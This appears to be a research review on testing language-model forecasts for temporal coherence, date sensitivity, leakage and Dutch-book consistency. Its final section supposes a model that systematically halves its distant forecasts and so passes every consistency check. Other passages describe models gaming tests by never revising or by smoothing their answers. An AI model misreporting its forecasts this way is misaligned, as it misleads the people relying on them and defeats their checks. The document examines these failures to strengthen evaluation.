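The studies don't all define error the same way, so a model can react too little by one standard and too much by another. Suppose a crowd's forecast goes from 50% to 70%, 85% and 95%, while a model's goes from 50% to 60%, back to 50%, and to 60% again. None of the model's revisions is larger than the crowd's, and one goes the wrong way, so the model seems to underreact. But its movement is 0.03 and its uncertainty falls by only 0.01, so it has excess movement. One such path isn't enough to prove either, but if a model behaved like this on average, EvolveCast would find gaps between its revisions and the crowd's, and the excess-movement test would indicate overreaction.

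Researchers have compared ways of measuring models' beliefs only within single studies, and nobody has applied one method to all three kinds of task. In Akke and colleagues' experiments, beliefs inferred from reasoning and from choices gave the same result. In EvolveCast, stated scores agreed with the crowd about as often as a measure based on the probabilities of the words in the answer, though that measure may mostly reflect how predictable the wording was. Asking only for the direction made a larger difference, and so did decoding beliefs from internal activity in the games.

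Akke and colleagues tested whether prior knowledge matters. Some prompts named the real chemicals, some replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the chemical properties, and some disguised the whole task with words such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". The models overreacted in all three versions, so overreaction does not require rich prior knowledge, and having that knowledge is not enough to prevent it. The comparison between the first two versions is weaker because both kept the real names of amino acids, which are involved in three of the six datasets.

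This result is also relevant to the entrenchment that He and colleagues found during reasoning. The models in their study received no new data, while the models choosing experiments received results in every round. A model might become more entrenched in its view as it reasons, then abandon that view too readily when data arrive. Akke and colleagues favour this explanation, but they didn't test the same models without new data.

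The strength of the evidence could plausibly explain why models overreact in some of these studies and are cautious in others, but this is largely untested. People overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. According to Akke and colleagues, *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that language models also overreact to weak signals in card-drawing tasks. A few experiments in a space of thousands of combinations could be weak evidence, while a market price close to 100% is strong evidence. Overreacting to the experiments and responding cautiously to the price would fit the human pattern, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures.

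Longer contexts had different effects in different settings. Extra headlines made the two larger reasoning models in EvolveCast more likely to predict a rise when the crowd hadn't moved. In the games, the models' revisions became smaller relative to those prescribed by Bayes' rule as the history grew. But more rounds also mean stronger accumulated beliefs, so the games don't isolate the effect of context length.

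Akke and colleagues removed the list of past results from the prompt and let two models use the data only through a statistical tool. The models then explored more widely, but the published comparison covers their choices of experiments and doesn't show whether their beliefs still moved too much.

Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting Using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) takes another approach to long contexts. According to Yuan and colleagues, Murphy's system keeps a structured written statement of its beliefs and updates it as evidence arrives, instead of adding each new article to a growing prompt. This could prevent the system from counting old news again at every step. But if the statement omits a detail that matters later, the system can no longer use it, and its next revision may be predictable. The updating is meant to be Bayesian, but that doesn't guarantee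 that the forecasts have the martingale property.

In EvolveCast, the smallest reasoning model often predicted rises when the crowd's forecast fell or stayed still, while the larger ones were more cautious. Training in reasoning raised agreement with the crowd from 26% to 35% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and from 22% to 34% for the Llama models. But the much larger models that chose experiments overreacted, so caution doesn't simply increase with size. No study has compared small and large models on the same sequence of evidence.

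A more decisive experiment would give several models the same questions and reports from sources of known reliability. For example, the researcher could tell the model that a source is right 60% of the time in one condition and 95% in another, and separately vary the number of earlier reports and the model's familiarity with the topic. Bayes' rule would give the correct size of each revision from the model's starting forecast, so the experiment wouldn't need crowd or market forecasts for comparison.

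## How should a forecast respond to a stated date or a knowledge cutoff?

A language model has access to the current date only if its prompt contains it. Researchers can therefore give it a later date and leave everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with a human forecaster. To use this as a test, we first need to work out how a coherent forecast should respond to the later date.

### Fixed deadlines and moving windows

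Let S(t) be the probability, as judged at the start, that the event has not happened by time t. S(t) can fall over time but never rise. If the event still hasn't happened at time t, the probability that it will happen by a deadline D is

p(t) = 1 − S(D) / S(t)

As the date advances, S(t) falls while S(D) stays the same, so the forecast falls. This holds for any pattern of risk, including the constant-hazard example, in which 50% drops to 29.3% after six quiet months. The forecast stays level only while the event can't happen. For example, a candidate can't win a November election in July, so moving the date from June to July is no reason to lower the forecast.

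Other news would arrive by time t, and some of it might raise the forecast. But by the law of total expectation, p(t) is already the average over all the other news that might have arrived by then, so a researcher can give a model a later date without inventing news to go with it.

If the question asks about the next w months instead, the window moves with the date and the forecast is

1 − S(t + w) / S(t)

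If the hazard is known and constant, the forecast chance of an event in the next 12 months is the same at every date. It rises if the risk is growing, and it falls during quiet periods if the forecaster is unsure of the hazard. For example, if the monthly chance seems equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the forecast for the next 12 months starts at 47%. A year without the event makes the lower rate more plausible, so the forecast for the following 12 months is 35%. A researcher should expect a level forecast only for something like a large earthquake in a well-studied region, where a quiet year gives little new information about the hazard.

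### When silence is evidence

These formulas apply only if the forecaster knows that the event hasn't happened yet. Changing "today is 1 January" to "today is 1 July" doesn't establish that. If the model's training data ended in December and it can't search the web, it has no information about whether the event happened in March, so the new date alone is no reason to change its forecast for the end of the year.

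The absence of a report is evidence only to the extent that the forecaster would have received one. Let h be the chance that the event has already happened, k the chance that it will happen between now and the deadline, and r the chance that the forecaster would have heard about it if it had happened. After hearing nothing, the forecast should be

[h(1 − r) + k] / (1 − hr)

In the 12-month example, h is 0.293 and k is 0.207 after six months.

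| Chance of having heard about the event (r) | Forecast after six months of silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 1 | 29% |

The question itself can also be evidence that the event has not happened yet. People rarely ask in July whether something will happen by December if it already happened in March, so it may be reasonable for a model to lower its forecast when only the stated date moves later. To avoid this ambiguity, a researcher can state in each prompt that the event has not happened as of the date given.

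### Changing only the date

A paired-date test asks the same question in two prompts with different dates. Both dates should fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, or the model may already know the answer. With one extra question, the test can check the size of the change as well as its direction. As of 1 January, let q be the forecast that the event will happen by the end of June, and p the forecast for the end of December. Let p′ be the forecast for the end of December as of 1 July, given that nothing has happened. The event can fail to happen all year only by failing to happen in both halves, so

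1 − p = (1 − q)(1 − p′)

Suppose a model gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of June and a 50% chance by the end of December. If the event hasn't happened by July 1 and there is no other relevant news, the December forecast should fall to 28.6% (0.20/0.70). Staying at 50% would leave out the effect of the lost time, and dropping to 10% would be too large a cut. The result doesn't depend on how the risk is spread over the months. This is the expected-evidence check described earlier, with "the event happens by June" as the evidence.

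The main practical difficulty is that a new date can change a model's answers for no good reason. The code that formats requests for many models inserts the current date into a hidden part of the prompt. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, varied this date for six open models on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions, where the date should be irrelevant. Switching between two dates in 2024–2026 changed whether the answer was right on a median of 6.6% of questions, and moving the date by one day did so on 4.3%.

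Zahran and colleagues ran the models without randomness, and repeating a prompt with the same date reproduced every answer exactly. Researchers usually measure readout noise by asking the same question repeatedly, but here they would have found none. A paired-date test needs a different control, such as testing several days around each date.

These effects seem to be mostly noise rather than a consistent trend. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui et al., 2026) tested nine models on dates throughout 2024. Across 27 combinations of model and dataset, the median correlation between the date and accuracy was 0.02, but individual correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.53, so a model can still show a trend on a particular set of questions. Step-by-step reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B, the only model checked for this, more sensitive to the date. This is a concern for forecasting, where models usually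 reason before they answer.

Both studies scored answers as right or wrong, so they don't show how many points a probability would move when the stated date changes. A researcher could measure that with questions where the date shouldn't matter, such as a question about the November election asked with a June date and then a July date. Varying the months would also help, because January dates changed the output of Llama 3.2 3B five times as much as its median date did. A researcher who always started in January could mistake that effect for a response to time passing.

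The hidden date should match the stated one too. None of the 11 evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the hidden date by default, so a model may get one date in the hidden text and another in the question. Existing forecasting studies don't isolate the effect of the stated date. In EvolveCast, for example, Yuan and colleagues changed the stated date and added a headline at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

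### Later deadlines

Anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2035, so a later deadline should never lower the probability. A researcher can check this on a single day, without knowing any outcomes.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran an early test of this kind, using quantities instead of probabilities. They wrote 50 questions about things that can change in only one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest or the men's 100-metre record, and asked for predictions for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Their score was (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the predictions and the expected order, so 0 means perfect order and 1 means complete reversal.

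Fluri and colleagues counted a score above 0.2 as a strong violation. GPT-3.5-turbo exceeded that threshold on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%. The predictions in these cases were badly out of order, since moving one prediction two places scores only 0.15 when there are five years and no ties. But the score doesn't measure the size of the reversals, so some of the violations may have involved tiny differences. Fluri and colleagues used the median of several runs to reduce random variation.

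Newer models do better on the general version of this rule, under which an event can't be more likely than another event that it implies. Yang and colleagues tested this in Prophet Arena, and most models scored very well. Those tests compared outcomes within one event, and a model can easily keep the probabilities in order when it lists them together. This is harder across separate queries. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 with web search about chains of related events, such as winning an election by at least 1% and by at least 5%. It scored 0.0186 on a measure where 0 means no violations.

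They then trained a smaller model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of questions and revise the probabilities together. The violations fell by 82.5%, and the Brier score on the original questions improved by 9.3%. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent values removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. The reasoning apparently helps the model identify which of two conflicting forecasts is wrong.

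A model can pass the ordering check by giving the same probability for every deadline. The paired-date equation can detect this. If a model gives 50% for both a June deadline and a December deadline, its answers imply that the event can't happen in the second half of the year. A forecast of 40% dated July would contradict them.

### Successive snapshots of documents

Researchers can also move the knowledge cutoff by giving a model all the documents published up to January, then all those up to April, and so on. If each snapshot contains the previous one and the model stays the same, information only accumulates, so a coherent forecaster's probabilities should form a martingale. Unlike changing only the stated date, this tests how the model responds to real news.

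A forecast can draw only on the archived documents that the model reads. If a search tool returns the ten most relevant articles from each snapshot, newer articles may displace an important January article from the April results. The model is then like the forgetful forecaster in the first section, even though the archive has grown. The simplest remedy is to keep every earlier document in the prompt and add the new ones, as long as they fit.

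Each prompt should also state the date its snapshot ends. Without that date, the model can't tell whether two months or eight have passed without a report. The archive also has to be broad enough for a missing report to be evidence that the event didn't happen, since r in the formula above is the chance that the documents would have mentioned the event.

### Comparing model versions

Successive versions of a model usually have later cutoffs, so their forecasts form a series over time. But the versions also differ in ability, training methods and habits of expression, so changes in the forecasts reflect these differences as well as what the models have learned about the world.

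Suppose the evidence justifies 80% on one question and 20% on another, and nothing relevant happens between the releases of two versions of a model. The old version is too cautious and gives 65% and 35%, while the new one gives 80% and 20%. Treating the differences of +15 and −15 points as revisions gives a Martingale Score of +1, which would indicate extreme entrenchment in a single forecaster. The score doesn't show entrenchment here, because the two versions are different forecasters and temporal coherence applies only to the forecasts of a single forecaster.

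Newer versions aren't always more accurate either. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models without search on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the Brier score was 0.183 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.192 for Opus 4.6, a small but statistically significant decline in accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5.

Li, Li and Cong say these questions fall after the cutoffs of all four Claude models, but they list cutoffs of January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6 and August 2025 for Opus 4.6. At least part of the list must be wrong, because it also shows Sonnet 4.6 being released a month before its training data ended. If the later cutoffs are correct, the newer models could have seen some of the answers and still did no better.

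A cleaner series would come from training the same model several times with the same method, each time on text up to a later date. Each training set would have to contain the previous one. Even then, the later models would have more data and might be more capable, and random differences between training runs would add noise.

### How later information gets in

In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already happened, as if from an earlier date. This gives results immediately, but it's vulnerable to leakage, which economists call lookahead bias. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this can happen in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

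A model's training data may contain information from after its published knowledge cutoff, which developers provide to tell users when the model's information may be out of date. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it supplied the correct date. This doesn't prove leakage, because people were already discussing a possible November visit in October and the date could have been a guess. According to Zahran and colleagues, a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues also found that models' effective cutoffs differ from the reported ones. The release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't later update the model or add recent facts to its hidden prompt.

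Search can also leak later information into a forecast. Websites update old pages without changing the publication date, so a date filter can let new text through. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Even if every page that mentions later events is removed, the ranking of the remaining pages can still reflect those events. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

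The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the reply at once. The answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no by 2035. Likewise, if a backtest run in 2024 includes a resolved question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in a benchmark by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, had this flaw. A model can exploit it without having seen any later text, as long as it knows it is in a backtest. To avoid this, researchers should use only questions that they could have graded by the time of the backtest, whatever the outcome.

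Questions written from news reports after the event have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One benchmark asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, a question nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues told their question-writing model to leave out any hint of a later date. This can remove hints from the wording, but it can't correct the bias in which events become news.

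### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model has already learned the outcome, a researcher can tell it to answer as if its knowledge ended earlier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this instruction on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. It worked on about 82.5% of direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who was president, and on 70% of questions about words whose meanings had changed.

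The success rate was only 19.2% when the later event was a cause that the question didn't mention. For example, a model told to assume a 2018 cutoff should answer that the next Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, but many models answer 2021 because their training data covers the pandemic. Forecasting questions are closer to this case, since many later events can influence a probability without appearing in the question.

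In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on the plain instruction by having models write one sentence restating the cutoff, then another recalling some relevant facts from before it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the questions with an unmentioned cause.

| Model | Instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall sentences |
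|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

Asai and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning does worse because it makes the model recall later facts. They also asked Llama whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The two recall sentences raised the success rate from 72% to 89.5%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a model that had only become more likely to say "no" would improve just as much.

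In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 when answering Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions resolved before April 2024, early enough for every model to have learned the answers in training. Another 276 or so resolved after January 2025, too late for any of them to have done so. The models had much better Brier scores on the older questions, and the instruction removed only 48% of the difference.

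Even a model that perfectly followed an instruction to forecast as if it were the start of 2023 might have done worse on the newer questions, because it would have been forecasting at least two years ahead on those and at most 15 months ahead on the older ones. Human forecasters did about equally well on the two groups, with early Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but they forecast soon after each question opened, so their scores don't reflect this difference.

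Comparing models with different cutoffs gives stronger evidence. On questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. DeepSeek probably did better because its training data ran to about the end of that year, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. On questions too recent for either model, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Each model's error also jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. A change in question difficulty can't easily explain jumps at two different dates.

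Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal this kind of leakage. An automated audit found no reference to later information in more than 98% of the reasoning the models wrote under the instruction, but their forecasts benefited from such information. The three models with special training in reasoning had a larger remaining gap than the other six (0.086 compared with 0.064 when they answered directly).

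Gao and colleagues found the opposite for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of the questions with an unmentioned cause, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. The tasks may explain why the findings differ. A model that knows the pandemic delayed the Olympics can work out that the expected answer is 2020, because it knows exactly which fact to set aside. It is much harder to work out what probability one would have given to an election result before knowing who won.

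Leakage doesn't always show up as a jump in error. In the Polymarket study by Li, Li and Cong, the Claude models scored slightly better on questions from after June 2025 than on those from before 2025. The two Qwen models also did better on the later questions, although their training data ended in 2023, so the later questions may have been easier. Leakage also seems to depend on how well known an event is. For the Claude models, heavily traded questions were no harder than obscure ones before 2025, but were harder after June 2025. Similarly, in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the instruction removed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, which receive far more coverage.

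### Why a leaking forecaster can pass

Suppose a model learned the answers to 100 questions in training and gives each question the same forecast, either 100% or 0%, in every snapshot. It never revises a forecast, so its mean revision, Martingale Score and excess movement are all zero. The paired-date equation also holds. If the event happened in October, the model gives 0% for June and 100% for December on both dates, and both sides of the equation are zero.

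A model with only a hint of the future can also pass the test. If the hint justifies starting at 80% instead of 50%, and the model then updates correctly on each new document, its expected revision is zero at every step, because the hint is part of its information set. The researcher is wrong about what information the model had, which the test doesn't check.

Leakage is easier to detect when it is intermittent. If a search in January returns a page that reveals the outcome and the search in April doesn't, a forecast close to 100% or 0% will tend to move back towards the middle. Forecasts move the other way when a model only partly follows an instruction to ignore outcomes it can recall. Suppose it gives 60% to the events that happened and 40% to those that didn't, then moves to 100% and 0% when a later snapshot reports the outcomes. The Martingale Score is +4, which looks like severe entrenchment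 but arises because the first forecasts used only part of the information the model had.

To detect steady leakage, a researcher can compare the model's first forecasts on similar questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. If the forecasts on the older questions are much closer to 0% or 100%, the model probably knew some of the answers. The researcher doesn't need to know the outcomes to make this comparison, but the two groups of questions must be equally hard to forecast. Using only questions that resolve after the model's release avoids leakage from its original training data, though search results can still reveal the answers if the researcher runs the forecasts after they are known.

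## Does passing the tests mean that the forecasts are good?

A model with access to the outcomes can pass every test, as can a model with almost no information about them. Suppose a forecaster picks a probability for each question at random and repeats it every month. Until the outcomes arrive, the tests can't detect a problem because the forecasts never change.

### What the tests miss

A forecaster can also pass the tests by ignoring evidence. Augenblick and Rabin point out that if a person overlooks a piece of news, her forecasts are still the right ones for someone who never received it. They see this partly as an advantage, since a rational person can miss a news item, though perhaps not a glaring one. For a language model with a search tool, it's a serious limitation, because a model that never opens the most relevant article can pass as easily as one that reads it.

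The excess-movement test can't detect unjustified jumps from 50%, and checking the mean revision as well doesn't always help. Suppose a model starts every question at 50%, then flips a coin to decide whether to move to 75% or 25%, and stays there. Its mean revision is about zero, its excess movement is zero, and the slope for the first step can't be calculated because all the starting forecasts are the same. You can't tell from the forecasts alone that the model became more confident for no reason.

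### Adding the outcome

The outcome can expose many of these forecasters. Excess movement for a revision from p to p′ is (2p − 1)(p − p′). If a forecaster gives a constant forecast p to a set of events, and a fraction q of them happen, the average final value is q. Mean excess movement is therefore

(2p − 1)(p − q) = (1 − 2p)(q − p)

This is zero if the forecaster is calibrated, so the test has become a partial test of calibration.

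| Forecast (p) | Share of events that happen (q) | Mean excess movement |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | +0.12 |
| 80% | 90% | −0.06 |
| 50% | 90% | 0 |

For a forecaster that never revises, movement is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and its average is the Brier score. Excess movement is therefore the actual Brier score minus p(1 − p), the score that a calibrated forecaster would get. In the second row, the actual score is 0.28 and the calibrated score is 0.16.

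The coin-flipping model now fails. If half of its events happen, the final step has a mean excess movement of +0.125 for forecasts of both 75% and 25%. But the test can still miss errors, because a forecast of 50% passes whatever happens and errors at different forecast levels can cancel out. For example, if events forecast at 80% happen 70% of the time and an equal number forecast at 30% happen 15% of the time, their mean excess movements are +0.06 and −0.06. An ordinary calibration check would find both errors because it looks at each forecast level separately.

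Even full calibration doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose 30% of a set of events happen. A forecaster who says 30% every time is coherent and calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster might give 90% to a quarter of the events and 10% to the rest, and also be calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.09, because it distinguishes the likely events from the unlikely ones.

### Does coherence accompany accuracy?

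Passing the tests could still be evidence of accuracy if coherent forecasters are usually accurate. He et al. compared the absolute value of the Martingale Score with the Brier score. Each data point covers more than 100 questions for one combination of model, prompt, reasoning method and subject.

In forecasting, Martingale Scores further from zero went with worse accuracy. For chain-of-thought reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. The association remained in regressions that controlled for the subject, reasoning method, model and prompt. DeepSeek R1, the least entrenched model, was also more likely than the others to revise towards the right answer.

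He et al. say they demonstrated causality, but regressions with these controls can't do that. Entrenchment alone would do little damage to forecasts that started out good. Suppose a model's first forecasts are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.20. Five steps with a slope of 0.04 would push them about 22% further from 50% and raise the score only to about 0.202. If the first forecasts were equally far from 50% on average but so overconfident that they scored 0.25, the same push would raise the score to 0.263. The damage therefore depends heavily on the first forecasts, and the listed controls don't include their accuracy.

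*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) also warns that when a model's forecasts move only slightly toward the truth, the model may have started well rather than updated badly. A model that starts by giving the right answer a 90% probability can gain only 10 more percentage points, while one that starts at 60% can gain 40.

Using the absolute value of the Martingale Score also creates a problem, because readout noise raises (worsens) the Brier score and lowers the Martingale Score. Where the Martingale Score is already negative, as it was in most of the forecasting debates, noise alone would make its absolute value and the Brier score rise together.

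The evidence doesn't extend to paper review, the other subject with known outcomes. He et al. describe the correlation as positive in every setting, but they acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't demonstrate it for paper review. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard. Paper review relies on judgment much as r/ChangeMyView does, so the missing evidence weakens the case for using the score on r/ChangeMyView, where no right answers exist.

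### Betting against fifteen models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a much stronger link between coherence and accuracy. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone's stated probabilities, like the ten-cent example in the first section. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their volatility, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked separately about each of the 14 events these ranges can form, such as "the return falls in the first or third range".

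A computer program then found the largest profit a trader could guarantee per unit staked. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges, which add up to 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to the combined range. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes a profit of 0.011 whatever happens.

This profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. If we make them coherent while keeping the largest change to any one forecast as small as possible, that largest change equals the profit. In the example, raising the first two forecasts by 1.1 points and lowering the third by 1.1 makes them coherent.

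The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91, so the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

Part of this correlation is mathematically necessary. If a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite, its average Brier score on the pair is 0.26 whichever happens. Changing both forecasts to 50% guarantees a score of 0.25. Fixing a contradiction can therefore improve the average score without any new knowledge.

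Next-day stock returns are also very hard to predict, so the models had little chance to show foresight. If the scaled returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster that used only the curve's probabilities would score about 0.205, near the middle of the range. The ranking probably depends more on how well the models turned past frequencies into probabilities than on how well they predicted the market.

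Leakage could add to the correlation. The returns date from August to December 2025, and several models have later knowledge cutoffs. A model that had memorised the returns would be perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent. None of the Brier scores is near zero, so memorisation can't have been widespread, but even a little could affect a ranking based on such small differences.

More importantly for the martingale property, Andrews and Sarkar tested coherence only among forecasts made as of the same day, though some of their other questions covered returns up to four days ahead. A model could give 14 perfectly consistent answers on Monday and another 14 on Tuesday, yet revise them in a predictable direction between the two days. The expected-evidence check is closer to the martingale property, but it had almost no correlation with accuracy on news questions in the study by Paleka, Sudhir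 and colleagues.

Coherence also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a real headline about the company increased its incoherence. They didn't measure accuracy in these variations, so the headline may have made the forecasts more accurate as well as less coherent. Random variation between runs explained little of the incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

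### Coherence as a training target

Developers could train models to be coherent without waiting for outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar report that an earlier paper by Andrews, *Revealed Rationality* (2026), proposed using the Dutch-book result for both evaluation and training. They suggest using the guaranteed profit as a training signal for groups of related forecasts. He et al. suggest training on the Martingale Score, and argue that if this also improved the Brier score, it would be new evidence that the Martingale Score measures reasoning quality. Kim et al.'s self-consistency loss already applies a similar idea to repeated answers.

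A model may learn to pass the test without forecasting better. The easiest way is never to revise its forecasts, which leaves no drift to penalise. Rewarding accuracy as well would discourage this, but it requires questions with known outcomes.

Smoothing is harder to notice. Suppose news typically moves the correct forecast by 5 points a day, and the model's answers also contain 5 points of independent noise. The model's mean excess movement is then 0.005 a day. If the model instead reports the average of today's and yesterday's answers, its mean excess movement is zero, because the remaining noise adds 0.00125 a day and the slower response to news subtracts the same amount.

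This model passes the excess-movement test, but its forecast now takes in half of each day's news a day late. A test of whether each revision predicts the next would detect this slow updating. A developer who trains on one test should therefore reserve others for evaluation.

The best evidence on training for consistency comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, in which Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts on groups of related questions. Their training penalty gave about equal weight to the Brier score, violations of logical rules, and distance from the original forecasts. The Brier score and distance terms discourage the model from removing contradictions by making up convenient numbers.

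They tested the method on 1,587 questions published after the small model's release, then repeated the experiment with parts of the method removed. The table shows the percentage change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements. "Ordering" means an event can't be more likely than an event it implies, and "totals" means the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%.

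| Method | Brier score | Ordering violations | Totals violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3 | −82.5 | −86.1 |
| No consistency penalty | −9.7 | −37.4 | −51.7 |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7 | −79.4 | −81.7 |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9 | −49.8 | −57.8 |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules | +4.0 | −100 | −100 |

The consistency penalty made the forecasts more consistent but not more accurate. Without it, the Brier score differed only slightly, well within what chance would produce. The model's access to GPT-5.1's reasoning mattered much more for accuracy. When GPT-5.1 received the list of rules and revised its own forecasts without further training, it removed every contradiction, but its forecasts became less accurate.

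In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the correct probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and changing it made it less accurate. The forecaster can use the rule to find the conflict, but needs evidence about the election to know which forecast to change.

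These results are encouraging because they show that developers can greatly reduce contradictions without losing accuracy, but they give little reason to expect that training for coherence alone would improve forecasts. And because the rules apply to forecasts made at the same time, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a model to satisfy the martingale property over months of real news.

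### Forecasters better than any human judge

If a model forecasts better than any expert, its disagreements with experts no longer suggest that it is wrong, and the outcomes that would test its forecasts may be decades away. But people can still notice when its forecasts contradict each other, even if they don't know which one is wrong. This is why Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed their consistency checks.

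Andrews and Sarkar tried this on questions that nobody can score yet, about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The average guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for GPT-OSS-120B's next-day forecasts. An examiner can make the test stricter by adding related questions, which can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. With each addition, a forecaster that makes up its answers separately will have more trouble keeping them consistent.

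A forecaster can pass these tests and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its answers are perfectly coherent, however many questions the examiner asks, because they all describe the same imaginary world.

A misleading forecaster can be much less obvious. Suppose the evidence justifies a 40% chance that a pension fund will be short of money on 1 January 2045, but a model always reports half the justified probability, in this case 20%. Halving every forecast also halves every revision. If the justified revisions average zero from every starting forecast, so do the reported ones, and the model passes the tests for drift and excess movement. If it also gives the opposite outcome an 80% chance and halves its conditional forecasts, it passes the checks on a single day's forecasts too.

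The outcomes would reveal the distortion, because events that the model puts at 20% would happen 40% of the time, and the mean excess movement would be +0.12. This question, however, does not resolve until 2045. An examiner can check for the same distortion in forecasts that resolve sooner, but a model that halves only its distant forecasts would pass that check too.
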